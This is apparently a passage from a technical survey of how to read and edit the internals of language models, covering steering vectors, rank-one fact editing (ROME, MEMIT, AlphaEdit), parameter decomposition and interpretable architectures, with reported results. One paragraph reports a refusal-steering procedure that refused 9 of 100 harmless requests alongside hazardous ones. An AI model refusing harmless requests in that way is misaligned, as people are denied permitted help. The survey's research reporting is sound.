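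In practice, trained steering came close to fine-tuning. Adila and colleagues added a small adapter, h → h + W₂W₁h with W₂W₁ of rank 8, after every layer of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its average accuracy over six tasks in reasoning, mathematics and reading was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, with about 0.04 per cent as many trained parameters. A single trained vector per layer, which could be folded into the model's biases, fell short of full fine-tuning by 1.7 to 4.7 points. Letting the shift depend on the input, as the adapter does, closed most of that gap.

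These adapters learned directly from the task, so the experiment shows what activation changes can achieve, but not whether a given weight update can be converted into an activation change. The adapters also don't fold exactly into the existing weights, because they multiply the whole stream.

Moving a change into the weights doesn't in itself reduce side effects. Xu and colleagues trained steering vectors, updates to one feed-forward matrix, and low-rank (LoRA) updates, then varied the strength of each. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, all three produced similarly shaped curves. As strength increased, preference for the target concept rose roughly linearly at first and then levelled off. The model's ability to give a valid answer was highest near zero strength and declined as the strength became more positive or more negative.

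In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) convert in the opposite direction, from LoRA updates to steering vectors. They scale an update by s, differentiate the activation with respect to s, and average the derivative over many inputs. The average is the best constant approximation in the least-squares sense. Error can arise because the activation does not change linearly with s or because the derivative differs between inputs. They bound both kinds of error with second derivatives, and report that the resulting vectors control single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods.

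This conversion can lose a rank-one edit's dependence on the input. If ΔW = abᵀ, the derivative of the matrix's output is (b·x)a, and its average is a times the average of b·x. Suppose b·x is 1 on the 5 per cent of inputs that contain a concept and 0 on the rest. The edit adds a to the output for only those inputs, while the steering vector adds 0.05a for every input. The steering vector keeps the direction of a but not the readout b·x, which rank-one edits to stored facts need to avoid changing other facts.

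## Editing a stored fact needs coordinates for a layer's input

Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and a researcher wants to change the answer to "Paris" without changing the model's answers about other buildings. The researcher could make a rank-one edit ΔW = abᵀ to a matrix that writes to the residual stream. Here a is a write vector for the stream, but b is a readout vector for the matrix's input, which lies in a different space.

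In a feed-forward layer W_out σ(W_in h), the input to W_out is

k = σ(W_in h),

with one entry per neuron, and there are usually several times as many neurons as stream dimensions. Changing the stream's coordinates by A turns the edit abᵀ into (Aa)bᵀ, which leaves b as it was. So no choice of geometry for the stream can settle when the edit should act. The strong claim can't even be stated for this edit, because a and b have different numbers of entries. Editing W_in instead only swaps the roles, since b then reads the stream and a changes the neurons.

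### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, call k a *key* and the layer's output v = W_out k a *value*. They build on work by Geva and colleagues, who described feed-forward layers as key-value memories neuron by neuron. Meng and colleagues treat the whole matrix W_out as one memory that stores many pairs, with W_out kᵢ ≈ vᵢ for each. Any matrix can be described this way, so the idea isn't specific to transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same editing method to Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

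A fact here consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". Meng and colleagues propose that the key at the last token of the subject's name identifies the subject, and that the value contains the information the model has stored about it. Attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the object.

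Their evidence comes from *causal tracing*. They add noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which lowers the probability of the correct answer, then restore some of the original activations and measure how much of that probability returns. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. At the last token of the subject, restoring the outputs of neighbouring feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6.

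### ROME's update

Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), first computes the key k by running the subject's name through the model after 50 short random texts and averaging the resulting keys. With all weights fixed, it then uses gradient descent to find a value v* for the layer's output at the subject's last token that makes the model give the new answer. A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to the original ones. This search finds a steering vector, r = v* − W_out k.

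The last step is to find a ΔW with ΔWk = r. There are many, and ROME chooses the one that changes the layer's output least on other keys. Let C be the second-moment matrix of the keys, the average of k′k′ᵀ over ordinary text. *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) reports that ROME estimates it from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia. The average squared change in output is then

E‖ΔWk′‖² = tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ).

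Minimising this subject to ΔWk = r, with a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, gives ΔW C = Λkᵀ, so ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The constraint fixes Λ = r/(kᵀC⁻¹k), and the result is

ΔW = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Suppose a layer has two input neurons with C = diag(4, 1), and its single output should rise by r = 1 on the key k = (1, 1). Then C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25, so ΔW = (0.2, 0.8). The average squared change in output on other keys is 0.2² · 4 + 0.8² · 1 = 0.8. The ordinary inner product would give (0.5, 0.5), the shortest update that raises the output by 1, but that average would then be 1.25. ROME puts less weight on the first neuron because that neuron is often strongly active on other inputs.

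ROME's update uses the same covariance correction as the Fisher discriminant, applied to keys instead of stream activations. If we whiten the keys with C^(−1/2), compute the shortest update in those coordinates and convert it back, we get ROME's update. Unlike the covariance in the Fisher discriminant, C is computed without subtracting the average key. A probe can subtract its average score with a bias, but a weight edit adds r in proportion to b·k′, so a response to the average key also counts as damage.

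In general, the smallest possible disturbance is ‖r‖²/(kᵀC⁻¹k), so some facts can be edited with less disturbance than others. In the example, the minimum disturbance for the same change in output is 4 for the key (1, 0) and 1 for the key (0, 1), which uses the less active neuron.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements they wrote for the purpose. They made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL. The new answer became more likely than the old one on practically every edited prompt and on 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer was true, that answer was still the more likely one in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Fine-tuning one layer on the same statements lowered this figure to 40.4 per cent.

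These are good results, but similar subjects have their own keys. Another fact about the same subject is a harder test, because the key identifies only the subject. ROME adds r whenever the text mentions the Space Needle, whether the question is about its city or its height. Whether the answer about its height stays the same depends on v* and the later layers.

### Many facts in one matrix

MEMIT, a successor to ROME from the same group, edits thousands of facts together. Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the new facts, the columns of R the wanted changes in output, and the columns of K₀ a large sample of keys to preserve. In the form given by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, the update is

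ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

MEMIT uses K₀K₀ᵀ where ROME uses C, but it doesn't require the new facts to be stored exactly. With one new fact and K₀K₀ᵀ = diag(4, 1), the update in the example becomes (0.11, 0.44). This update has the same direction as ROME's but raises the output by only 0.56. Giving the preserved keys less weight would bring the increase closer to 1. MEMIT also divides the wanted change among several neighbouring layers. The stream adds up their outputs, so each matrix needs only a small edit.

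Fang and colleagues argue that this compromise degrades the preserved knowledge as edits accumulate. Their method, AlphaEdit, finds the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and keeps only those whose eigenvalues are nearly zero. If P is the projection onto these directions, then PK₀ = 0, so an edit of the form ΔWP doesn't change the layer's outputs for the preserved keys, however large the edit is. AlphaEdit chooses the edit of this form that best fits the new facts, with one penalty on the edit's size and another on changes to the outputs for the keys of earlier edits.

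ROME's geometry is similar, because its factor C⁻¹ already favours directions that other keys hardly use. As C's eigenvalues in those directions approach zero, ROME's update for a single fact approaches the projected edit r(Pk)ᵀ/(kᵀPk). If the second eigenvalue in the example falls from 1 to 0.01, ROME's update is (0.0025, 0.9975), close to the projected edit's (0, 1).

Fang and colleagues prove that the edits leave preserved knowledge unchanged, but the proof requires eigenvalues of exactly zero. These are rare in practice, so their method treats every eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero, which makes the guarantee approximate. The guarantee also covers only the keys in the sample. The table shows their results on CounterFact after 2,000 edits, made in batches of 100. All figures are percentages of cases in which the desired answer was the more likely of two answers.

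| Model and method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 8B, before editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J 6B, before editing | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| ROME | 57.5 | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

Choosing between the two answers at random would score 50 in every column. ROME, which Meng and colleagues never intended for large numbers of edits, therefore nearly destroyed both models' ability to tell the answers apart, and MEMIT did much the same to LLaMA3. AlphaEdit did far better but still lost 22 points on similar subjects in LLaMA3, so protecting a sample of keys doesn't protect everything related to the edited facts.

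### What happens as edits accumulate

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated these experiments with the original code, got almost the same scores at 2,000 edits, and then continued to 10,000. (Their background section prints ROME's formula without C, which is the Euclidean update from the example, but this doesn't affect their experiments.) The table shows the percentage of edited prompts on which the new answer was the more likely one.

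| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

At 5,000 edits, all four models were at chance. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have used up the unoccupied directions. GPT-J's recovery to 97.8 per cent after another 5,000 edits is hard to reconcile with that explanation, though they leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation. Other tests give firmer evidence of damage. The F1 score of Llama 3 8B on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. Even at 2,000 edits, the edited models often wrote incoherent text, though Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the edits or a fault in the code caused this.

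AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, but worked well on Qwen2.5. For Gemma 2, the suspected cause is the normaliser between the layer's output and the residual stream, which also interferes with folding steering interventions into the weights.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation of why edits do damage. For each principal direction of a layer's activations, Ren and colleagues divide the change an edit causes along that direction by the typical size of activations along it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value of the activations was more than a million times the smallest, so even a tiny change can exceed the normal signal in the weakest directions. This doesn't show that the output suffers, because later layers may ignore those directions. Ren and colleagues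 say they don't assume the directions are meaningful.

They also observed that the strongest directions stayed fairly stable under early sequential edits while the weak ones deteriorated quickly, which matters more for the choice of coordinates. AlphaEdit computes its projection once, from the unedited model, and relies entirely on the weak directions of the keys. If keys drift in the same way, the projection gradually stops protecting the right inputs. This would fit the decline after several thousand edits, but nobody has yet shown that it is the cause.

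In the experiments, parameter-editing methods consistently harmed core abilities. A simple retrieval baseline, which looks up the new information when a question comes in and leaves the weights unchanged, did better in every condition tested.

However, accumulating edits may not always be harmful. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) examines several methods that share a normalisation step and are used for long sequences of edits. It compares applying the second half of a sequence alone with applying it after the first half, and reports that the early edits made the later ones more stable.

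Some editing methods appear stable only because they fail to make the edits. *HiEdit* (2026) made 8,000 edits one at a time and found that rival methods often scored well on unrelated facts only because they had not learned the new ones. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same for two methods that seemed stable over 250 edits. All the methods in that study had declined sharply by 50 edits, though for different reasons. Fine-tuned models retained recent edits much better than early ones, which indicates forgetting. WISE, which keeps edits in a separate memory, did equally badly on both, which suggests interference between edits.

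Edits that share a subject should be especially likely to interfere with each other, because their keys are nearly the same. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduces a method for same-subject editing. The method's overall score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.3 per cent after 20 edits to 59.2 per cent after 40.

### Whether locating a fact helps to edit it

Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits generalised best at roughly the middle layers where causal tracing had shown large effects, and they took this as confirmation that they had found where the facts are stored. Their comparison averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues asked whether tracing predicts the best layer for editing an individual fact.

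Hase et al. (2023) edited 652 facts that GPT-J knew, testing each one at several layers. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

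The 94.7 per cent probably overstates how much the choice of layer matters. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance must come from the difference between the last layer and the rest, and tracing had little left to explain. But the lack of variance can't account for the whole result. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with MEMIT and fine-tuning, and with other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model recall a fact from a noisy version of the subject's name, which is the input that causal tracing uses.

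Hase and colleagues' explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to. Because the layers' outputs are added together in the stream, an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. Causal tracing finds where the information is present during a run, but a change may be more effective elsewhere. Similarly, the best readout of a concept need not be the best way to change it. Hase and colleagues don't dismiss tracing, which also pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME does work best on average. Their experiments cover short factual prompts and two models of at most 6 billion parameters.

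### Editing a fact by steering

A fact can also be changed without touching the weights. Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, collect about 100 paraphrases of a prompt, and sometimes prompts about its logical consequences, and record the last activation before the unembedding. They do this once for the plain prompts and once with an instruction that makes the model give the new answer. They then fit a map from the first set of activations to the second,

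m(h) = Ah + b,

where A and b are chosen so that the mapped activations have the mean and covariance of the second set. (Among all such maps, this one moves the activations least if both sets are Gaussian.) In one dimension, if the old activations have mean 0 and variance 4 and the new ones have mean 1 and variance 1, the map is 0.5h + 1. It moves 0 to 1 and 3 to 2.5, whereas adding the mean difference would move 3 to 4. If the covariances are equal, the map simply adds the mean difference.

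SAKE applies the map only when a representation of the prompt lies within a fixed distance of the centre of the collected prompts. Like ROME's key, this test determines which inputs the edit affects. It doesn't have to be linear or use a layer's internal activations, because separate code performs it while the model runs. One could fold the map into the unembedding, but not the test or any other choice of which tokens to steer.

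Scialanga and colleagues tested *ripple effects*, or how well edits carry over to related questions. If a country's president changes, the answer to "Who is the president's son?" should change too, but the country's capital should stay the same. They tested 885 edits, one at a time. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, first for GPT-2 XL and then for Llama 2 7B. ActAdd steers with a constant vector.

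| Method | Two-step questions, type I | Two-step questions, type II | Other names for the subject | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 38.6, 27.5 | 16.7, 8.3 | 52.0, 47.7 | 39.4, 29.9 |
| ActAdd | 26.6, 9.6 | 29.2, 18.1 | 42.1, 47.7 | 50.7, 59.4 |
| SAKE | 50.0, 44.3 | 33.3, 27.6 | 54.6, 53.3 | 58.4, 56.9 |

ROME's low scores in the last column are to be expected, since its key identifies only the subject. SAKE did better than ROME throughout, but the comparison on two-step questions is uneven because SAKE was fitted using prompts about logical consequences, while ROME used only the fact itself. When Scialanga and colleagues gave MEMIT ten such prompts as additional edits, it did worse than ROME on two-step questions and on other names for the subject. This is probably because prompts about one subject produce similar keys but require different outputs, and a matrix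 can't give two outputs for the same key.

Matching the covariance also made edits carry over to more paraphrases. On CounterFact, SAKE gave the new answer to 84.9 per cent of paraphrases in GPT-2 XL and 82.0 per cent in Llama 2. A version that used the same distance test but added only the mean difference did so for 35.5 and 40.7 per cent.

Weight changes can support reasoning if they come from broader training. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains models on stories that contain the new facts and on multi-step questions. Over five successive batches of edits, performance on earlier batches fell only modestly, and MMLU scores did not drop. ROME's poor ripple effects may therefore come more from fitting one value to one prompt than from storing facts in weights.

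SAKE's edits also persisted more often than ROME's when a prompt cast doubt on the new fact. For two kinds of such prompt, Llama 2 edited with SAKE still gave the new answer in 92.0 and 98.7 per cent of cases, compared with 1.3 and 23.3 per cent with ROME. This is partly because SAKE acts after the last layer, so no later layer can undo the edit. For the same reason, the model can't use the new fact in its earlier computation, and the edit may or may not carry over to consequences that the fitting prompts don't cover.

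*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) therefore moves the intervention to a range of middle and late layers, chosen by tracing which components contribute to the edited answer. It reports more consistent results than with steering at the last layer alone, which suggests that localisation can help in choosing where to steer. This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who tested a different kind of localisation against weight edits.

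## Coordinates taken from the weights or built in during training

Every weight matrix already contains readout and write vectors, so a researcher could take coordinates from the weights instead of fitting them to activations. Writing a matrix W as a sum of rank-one components,

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ,

gives component c a vector v_c that reads the matrix's input and a vector u_c that writes to its output. Deleting or altering a component is then a weight edit. The trouble is that the same matrix has infinitely many such sums. The two-by-two identity matrix, for example, equals

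(1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ + (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ,

but it also equals

(1, 0)(1, −1)ᵀ + (1, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ.

In the first sum, each component reads and writes with the same vector, while in the second, each component's read and write vectors are 45 degrees apart. The matrix alone gives no reason to prefer either sum.

### Parameter decomposition

*Parameter decomposition* splits a weight matrix into a sum of components, chosen by how the model uses the matrix. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, list four requirements. The components must add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few of them as possible. Deleting any combination of the components that an input doesn't need must also leave the model's output on that input unchanged. An auxiliary network learns which components each input needs.

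In the example, suppose every input is a multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1). Each input then needs only one component of the first sum, whereas the input (0, 1) needs both components of the second. If the inputs are instead multiples of (1, 0) or (1, 1), the second sum is sparser. So whether a component reads and writes with the same vector depends on the activations as well as the weights, and starting from the weights still requires looking at activations.

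Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute. VPD, from April 2026, was the first version of the method to decompose a whole language model, and that model had only four layers. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore decompose only what the model uses on chosen inputs and put the rest of each matrix into one catch-all component. They tried this on a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". The decomposition found 248 components, about five per matrix. Deleting the components specific to the two completions stopped the model from producing either, and its predictions on other text changed by a KL divergence of less than 0.01 nats.

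They then swapped the write vectors, but not the readout vectors, within each of two pairs of components. They also had to rescale the write vectors to compensate for differences in the components' scores. For example, if the numpy component scores 2 on its own prompt and the pandas component scores 4 on its own prompt, the pandas write vector has to double in length when it moves to the numpy component. The edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including in ordinary code, and the divergence on most other tokens stayed below 0.1 nats.

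This is good evidence for the weak claim, because the swap works only if a researcher can separate and recombine a component's two vectors, and the decomposition wasn't optimised for that. It can't support the strong claim, because one pair was in a feed-forward layer's output matrix and the other in an attention layer's value matrix, so in both cases the readout and write vectors lie in different spaces. The same is true of ROME's edits to stored facts.

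A decomposition fitted to the two prompts alone reproduced both completions, but deleting its components damaged other text. Two prompts determine v_c only in the few directions their activations span, and v_c is arbitrary in all other directions. A discriminant fitted to too few examples has a similar problem. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short memorised completions are easy targets, and that a model may implement the same behaviour several times, so a decomposition misses some copies.

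### Tying components to activation features

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use activations more directly. Their method, ASPD, approximates the output of a matrix for input x as

ŷ = Σ g_c (v_c·x) u_c,

where each gate g_c is 1 or 0. The gates come from a sparse autoencoder that they train at the same time on the residual stream, so component c acts only when feature c is active. Training reduces both the autoencoder's reconstruction error and the difference between ŷ and the matrix's real output.

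A component now has three vectors. The autoencoder's encoder row determines whether the component acts, v_c determines how strongly, and u_c is the vector it writes. This is further from the strong claim than an ordinary rank-one component is, because reading alone takes two vectors. A simpler version, PD Transcoder, uses the same vector for both parts of the reading.

To test whether the components allow precise edits, Cao and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on the matrix's output and picked one of its features as the target. They deleted from the matrix the components with the largest estimated effect on that feature, then ran the model on a million tokens. *Localisation* is the change in the target feature divided by the change in the other features. They divided this by the localisation from deleting the same number of random components, so a ratio of 1 means the chosen components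 did no better than random ones. For one matrix in each model, the table gives the ratio for a single target feature and then for several targets at once.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1, 2.8 | 2.7, 1.8 | 6.7, 11.1 |
| PD Transcoder | 3.0, 2.4 | 4.3, 4.0 | 2.5, 2.0 |
| VPD | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.8 |

The ratios for Qwen-3-8B exaggerate ASPD's advantage. Before the division, its localisation for a single target was 0.053, against 0.050 for PD Transcoder and 0.020 for VPD. Most of the gap between 6.7 and 2.5 must therefore come from the random deletions, which were less localised for ASPD. A localisation of 0.053 also means that the other features changed about 19 times as much as the target on this measure.

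VPD's poor results may be due more to its training than to the idea behind it. In one test, a language model was shown four texts on which one component was active and one on which a different component was active, and had to pick the odd one out. For VPD components in the two larger models, it succeeded 20 to 22 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 20 per cent. For ASPD components, it succeeded 62 and 57 per cent of the time. A VPD decomposition that had worked at this scale might also have supported better edits.

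Cao and colleagues also examined whether a component writes what it detects. A language model rated, from 1 to 3, the similarity between texts that activate a component and texts that activate the output feature that component affects most. For ASPD on Qwen-3-8B, the average rating was 0.61 higher than for random pairs. The two meanings are related but shouldn't be expected to be identical, since a layer that only wrote what it read would compute nothing. In GPT-2 small, for instance, a component that responds to names like NBC and Fox feeds into one that writes a broader concept of news. A readout vector and a write vector taken from this pair would represent different concepts.

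### One vector for reading and editing parameters

*DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu et al., 2026) comes much closer to the strong claim. It uses the columns of a weight matrix unchanged. The matrix's output is Σ fᵢwᵢ, where wᵢ is column i and fᵢ is the activation that multiplies it. The method estimates an average Jacobian J from this output to the final activation, as the Jacobian lens does for the residual stream. Multiplying Jwᵢ by the unembedding matrix then predicts how raising fᵢ would change every token's score.

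For a concept, they average the unembedding vectors of its tokens and subtract the average for other concepts, which gives a vector s. They carry s back to the matrix's output as

d = Jᵀs.

The dot product d·wᵢ measures how much column i promotes the concept. The same vector, scaled to length one and written d̂, also supplies the edits:

weaken the concept: wᵢ → wᵢ − λ(d̂·wᵢ)d̂

strengthen the concept: wᵢ → wᵢ + λ‖wᵢ‖d̂.

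In tests on nine models, the readouts predicted the sign of small changes in token scores 98.0 per cent of the time. Edits to 21 models shifted the probabilities of the target tokens in the predicted direction. One vector can therefore both measure and change a column's effect on chosen words, but it may not be the best one to add. Like the token vectors of the Jacobian lens, d is a readout vector that researchers add without converting it. Gu and colleagues' steering test suggests that a converted d might have fewer side effects.

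Strengthening the concept in column i changes the matrix by λ‖wᵢ‖d̂eᵢᵀ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The write vector is d̂, but the readout vector is eᵢ, so unit i determines when the edit acts. If its activation fᵢ is 2 on one input and −1 on another, the same edit promotes the concept on the first and suppresses it on the second. The edit's precision therefore depends on what unit i responds to.

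### The model's own neurons

Many interpretability researchers have considered individual neurons poor units of analysis because a neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they rarely occur together. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped propose that explanation, argued that it was mostly wrong. The newsletter thezvi quotes his argument at length.

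Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (presumably the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. On his account, a neuron grows offshoots as it generalises. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He argues that a well-known neuron in an image network, which seemed to respond to cats and cars, actually detects a V shape. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that fired on "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The decoded addresses also contained "pr" words.

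Some people at OpenAI called the work a major moment in scientific history, while several interpretability researchers thought it was fine but no more than that. thezvi considers it solid but partly overstated, and points out that the two figures behind the apparent jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent of neurons being interpretable aren't comparable. A more basic worry about the method is that someone who keeps looking for a unifying concept will often find one, and "one main job with offshoots" is a generous standard. The claim would be much more convincing if the descriptions predicted the neurons' activity on new text better than descriptions borrowed from other neurons did.

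If a concept had its own neuron, the strong claim would hold almost automatically in neuron coordinates. The vector eᵢ reads neuron i, adding αeᵢ to the neuron activations changes it, and adding an edit of the form aeᵢᵀ to the layer's output matrix changes what it writes. These coordinates also can't be rotated freely, because the layer applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately. In the residual stream, though, the neuron still reads with one vector and writes with another.

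But even if every neuron has one narrow role, sentiment could still depend on hundreds of neurons, and reading or changing it would again mean choosing weights for all of them. Cammarata expects a concept like deception to break up into smaller building blocks. The offshoots he describes also matter for editing, because changing what the "do it yourself" neuron writes would also affect text containing "iy".

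Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, does not expect neurons to be enough. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he predicts that researchers will need different tools for different parts of a model. He suggests using a subspace-finding method for the residual stream and parameter decomposition for attention, and thinks feed-forward layers are already fairly sparse and tractable. If he is right, the weak claim would still be true in principle, because one frame can express everything, but it would lose much of its practical value.

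### Giving each output coordinate its own expert

Researchers can also design a network so that its stored coordinates are easier to read. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad et al., 2026) modifies a common design in which each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Normally, every selected expert can write to the whole residual stream. In the modified design, MoWE, the router selects 38 of 768 experts per token. Each expert reads all 768 coordinates of the stream but writes to just one, so different experts in a layer can't overwrite each other.

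In MoWE, unlike in an ordinary transformer, the stream's axes are part of the design, because rotating them would produce a different architecture. This guarantee holds only within a single layer, since attention and later layers can still mix the coordinates.

Mankash and colleagues measured readability by having a language model describe each coordinate from passages where it was strongly active, then testing how much better that description fitted new passages for the coordinate than descriptions borrowed from other coordinates did. A control of this kind would help test Cammarata's claim. MoWE's coordinates scored 0.523, against 0.375 for a dense model and 0.268 for a standard mixture of experts. Features from a sparse autoencoder on the dense model scored 0.489, so the built-in coordinates were about as readable as fitted ones. MoWE predicted text slightly better than the dense model,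 with a loss of 2.417 nats per token against 2.452, but worse than the standard mixture of experts, which reached 2.22 with 3.3 per cent more computation per token.

Two case studies used the coordinates to intervene on the model. The model completes "A right angle is 90" with "degrees". Mankash and colleagues recorded the values of seven coordinates active on that prompt and added them to the activations on "A rectangle has four". The prediction changed from "sides" to "degrees".

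In the other study, a detector read 15 coordinates to recognise hazardous requests. When it detected one, the researchers added a fixed pattern over seven coordinates, stored from one example of a refusal. With this procedure, the model began its answer with a refusal on 99 of 100 hazardous requests and 9 of 100 harmless ones. The same procedure on the dense model produced refusals for only two hazardous requests and no harmless ones.

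The refusal study is a practical case of the weak claim. Detection and steering use the same coordinates, without an encoder or decoder in between, but different vectors. This makes sense because recognising a hazardous request and starting a refusal are different concepts. The test covers only the first token of the answer, and the comparison with the dense model doesn't show whether the dense model's detector or its steering pattern was at fault.

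### Legible transformers

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, constrains what units detect instead of where they write. For a feed-forward layer with input x, his model first computes two sets of values,

A = σ(W_a x) and B = σ(W_b x),

where σ is the logistic function, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. It then combines matching entries into A·B, which stands for "A and B", and A·(1 − B), which stands for "A but not B". An unconstrained matrix writes the results to the stream. Attention layers apply the same construction to the values that they move between tokens.

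An ordinary neuron responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, so strong evidence for A can make up for missing evidence for B. With equal weights, scores of 5 and −2 give the same sum as 1.5 and 1.5. If A and B are each between 0 and 1, the product A·B is close to 1 only when both values are, so editing the output of a unit that computes this product has an effect only when both conditions hold.

Values near 0 or 1 are easiest to read, so training penalises v(1 − v) for each value v. Pushed too hard, this penalty kills units. Its average is

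E[v(1 − v)] = μ(1 − μ) − Var(v),

where μ is the unit's average value. A useful detector that equals 1 on a fifth of tokens and 0 on the rest has μ = 0.2 and a variance of 0.16, which gives a penalty of zero. A dead unit that always equals 0 has a penalty of zero as well, and is much easier to learn. Oskin fixes this by requiring a minimum variance for each unit. In the resulting model, 78 per cent of the feed-forward values and 50 per cent of the attention values are decisive and depend on context, and he reports that prediction quality matches a conventional model's.

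Reading and editing this model still takes three frames:

| Purpose | Frame |
|---|---|
| Reading what a unit writes, in terms of tokens | A separate learned map for each layer (a tuned lens) |
| A lasting change tied to a particular token | The embedding |
| A change in behaviour | Mean differences between the layer's own activations |

The tuned lens is needed because the raw unembedding gives unreadable results in the middle layers, where Oskin describes the activations as rotated relative to the vocabulary. Even with the lens, only about half of the feed-forward units write something that corresponds to a category of words, although most are selective detectors. The concepts without names are mostly abstract, and the model spreads them over many units.

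This counts against the strong claim, especially because the model was built for readability. If one vector could be used to read a token, write it and change behaviour, it would probably be found in a model like this. The weak claim is better supported, at least within one layer, where a researcher can express all of these vectors in the same coordinates. But a reading map fitted to one layer doesn't work on the next, so no single fitted coordinate system covers the whole network.

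Oskin reports that edits in the deep layers are 50 to 184 times more local than edits to a conventional neuron. Some of this probably follows from sparsity. Editing a unit that fires on one token in 200 affects a hundredth as many tokens as editing a neuron that is active on half of them, even if both edits write the same vector. So the gain may come mainly from a better readout, which determines when the edit acts, and is weak evidence about which vector is best to write.

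Oskin can also train the units not to fire together, which makes them more independent. In one case, a concept that had involved 562 units ended up in a single editable unit, without reducing prediction quality. Sharing units between concepts may help a model handle new combinations, though, and Oskin hasn't measured whether this training weakens that ability.

### Language models that read weights

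In all of these methods, a person or a fitted procedure picks the coordinates. On 2 November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in a blog post that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, could work directly with the weights of other networks, which they call *weight-space programming*. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) defines it as reading and writing weights from a description in ordinary language, without an optimiser. According to Kundu's summary in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Astra named the game that each of four small networks played after looking at their printed weights. It also repaired a network that drove a simulated car into a ramp, by changing 3.5 per cent of its weights.

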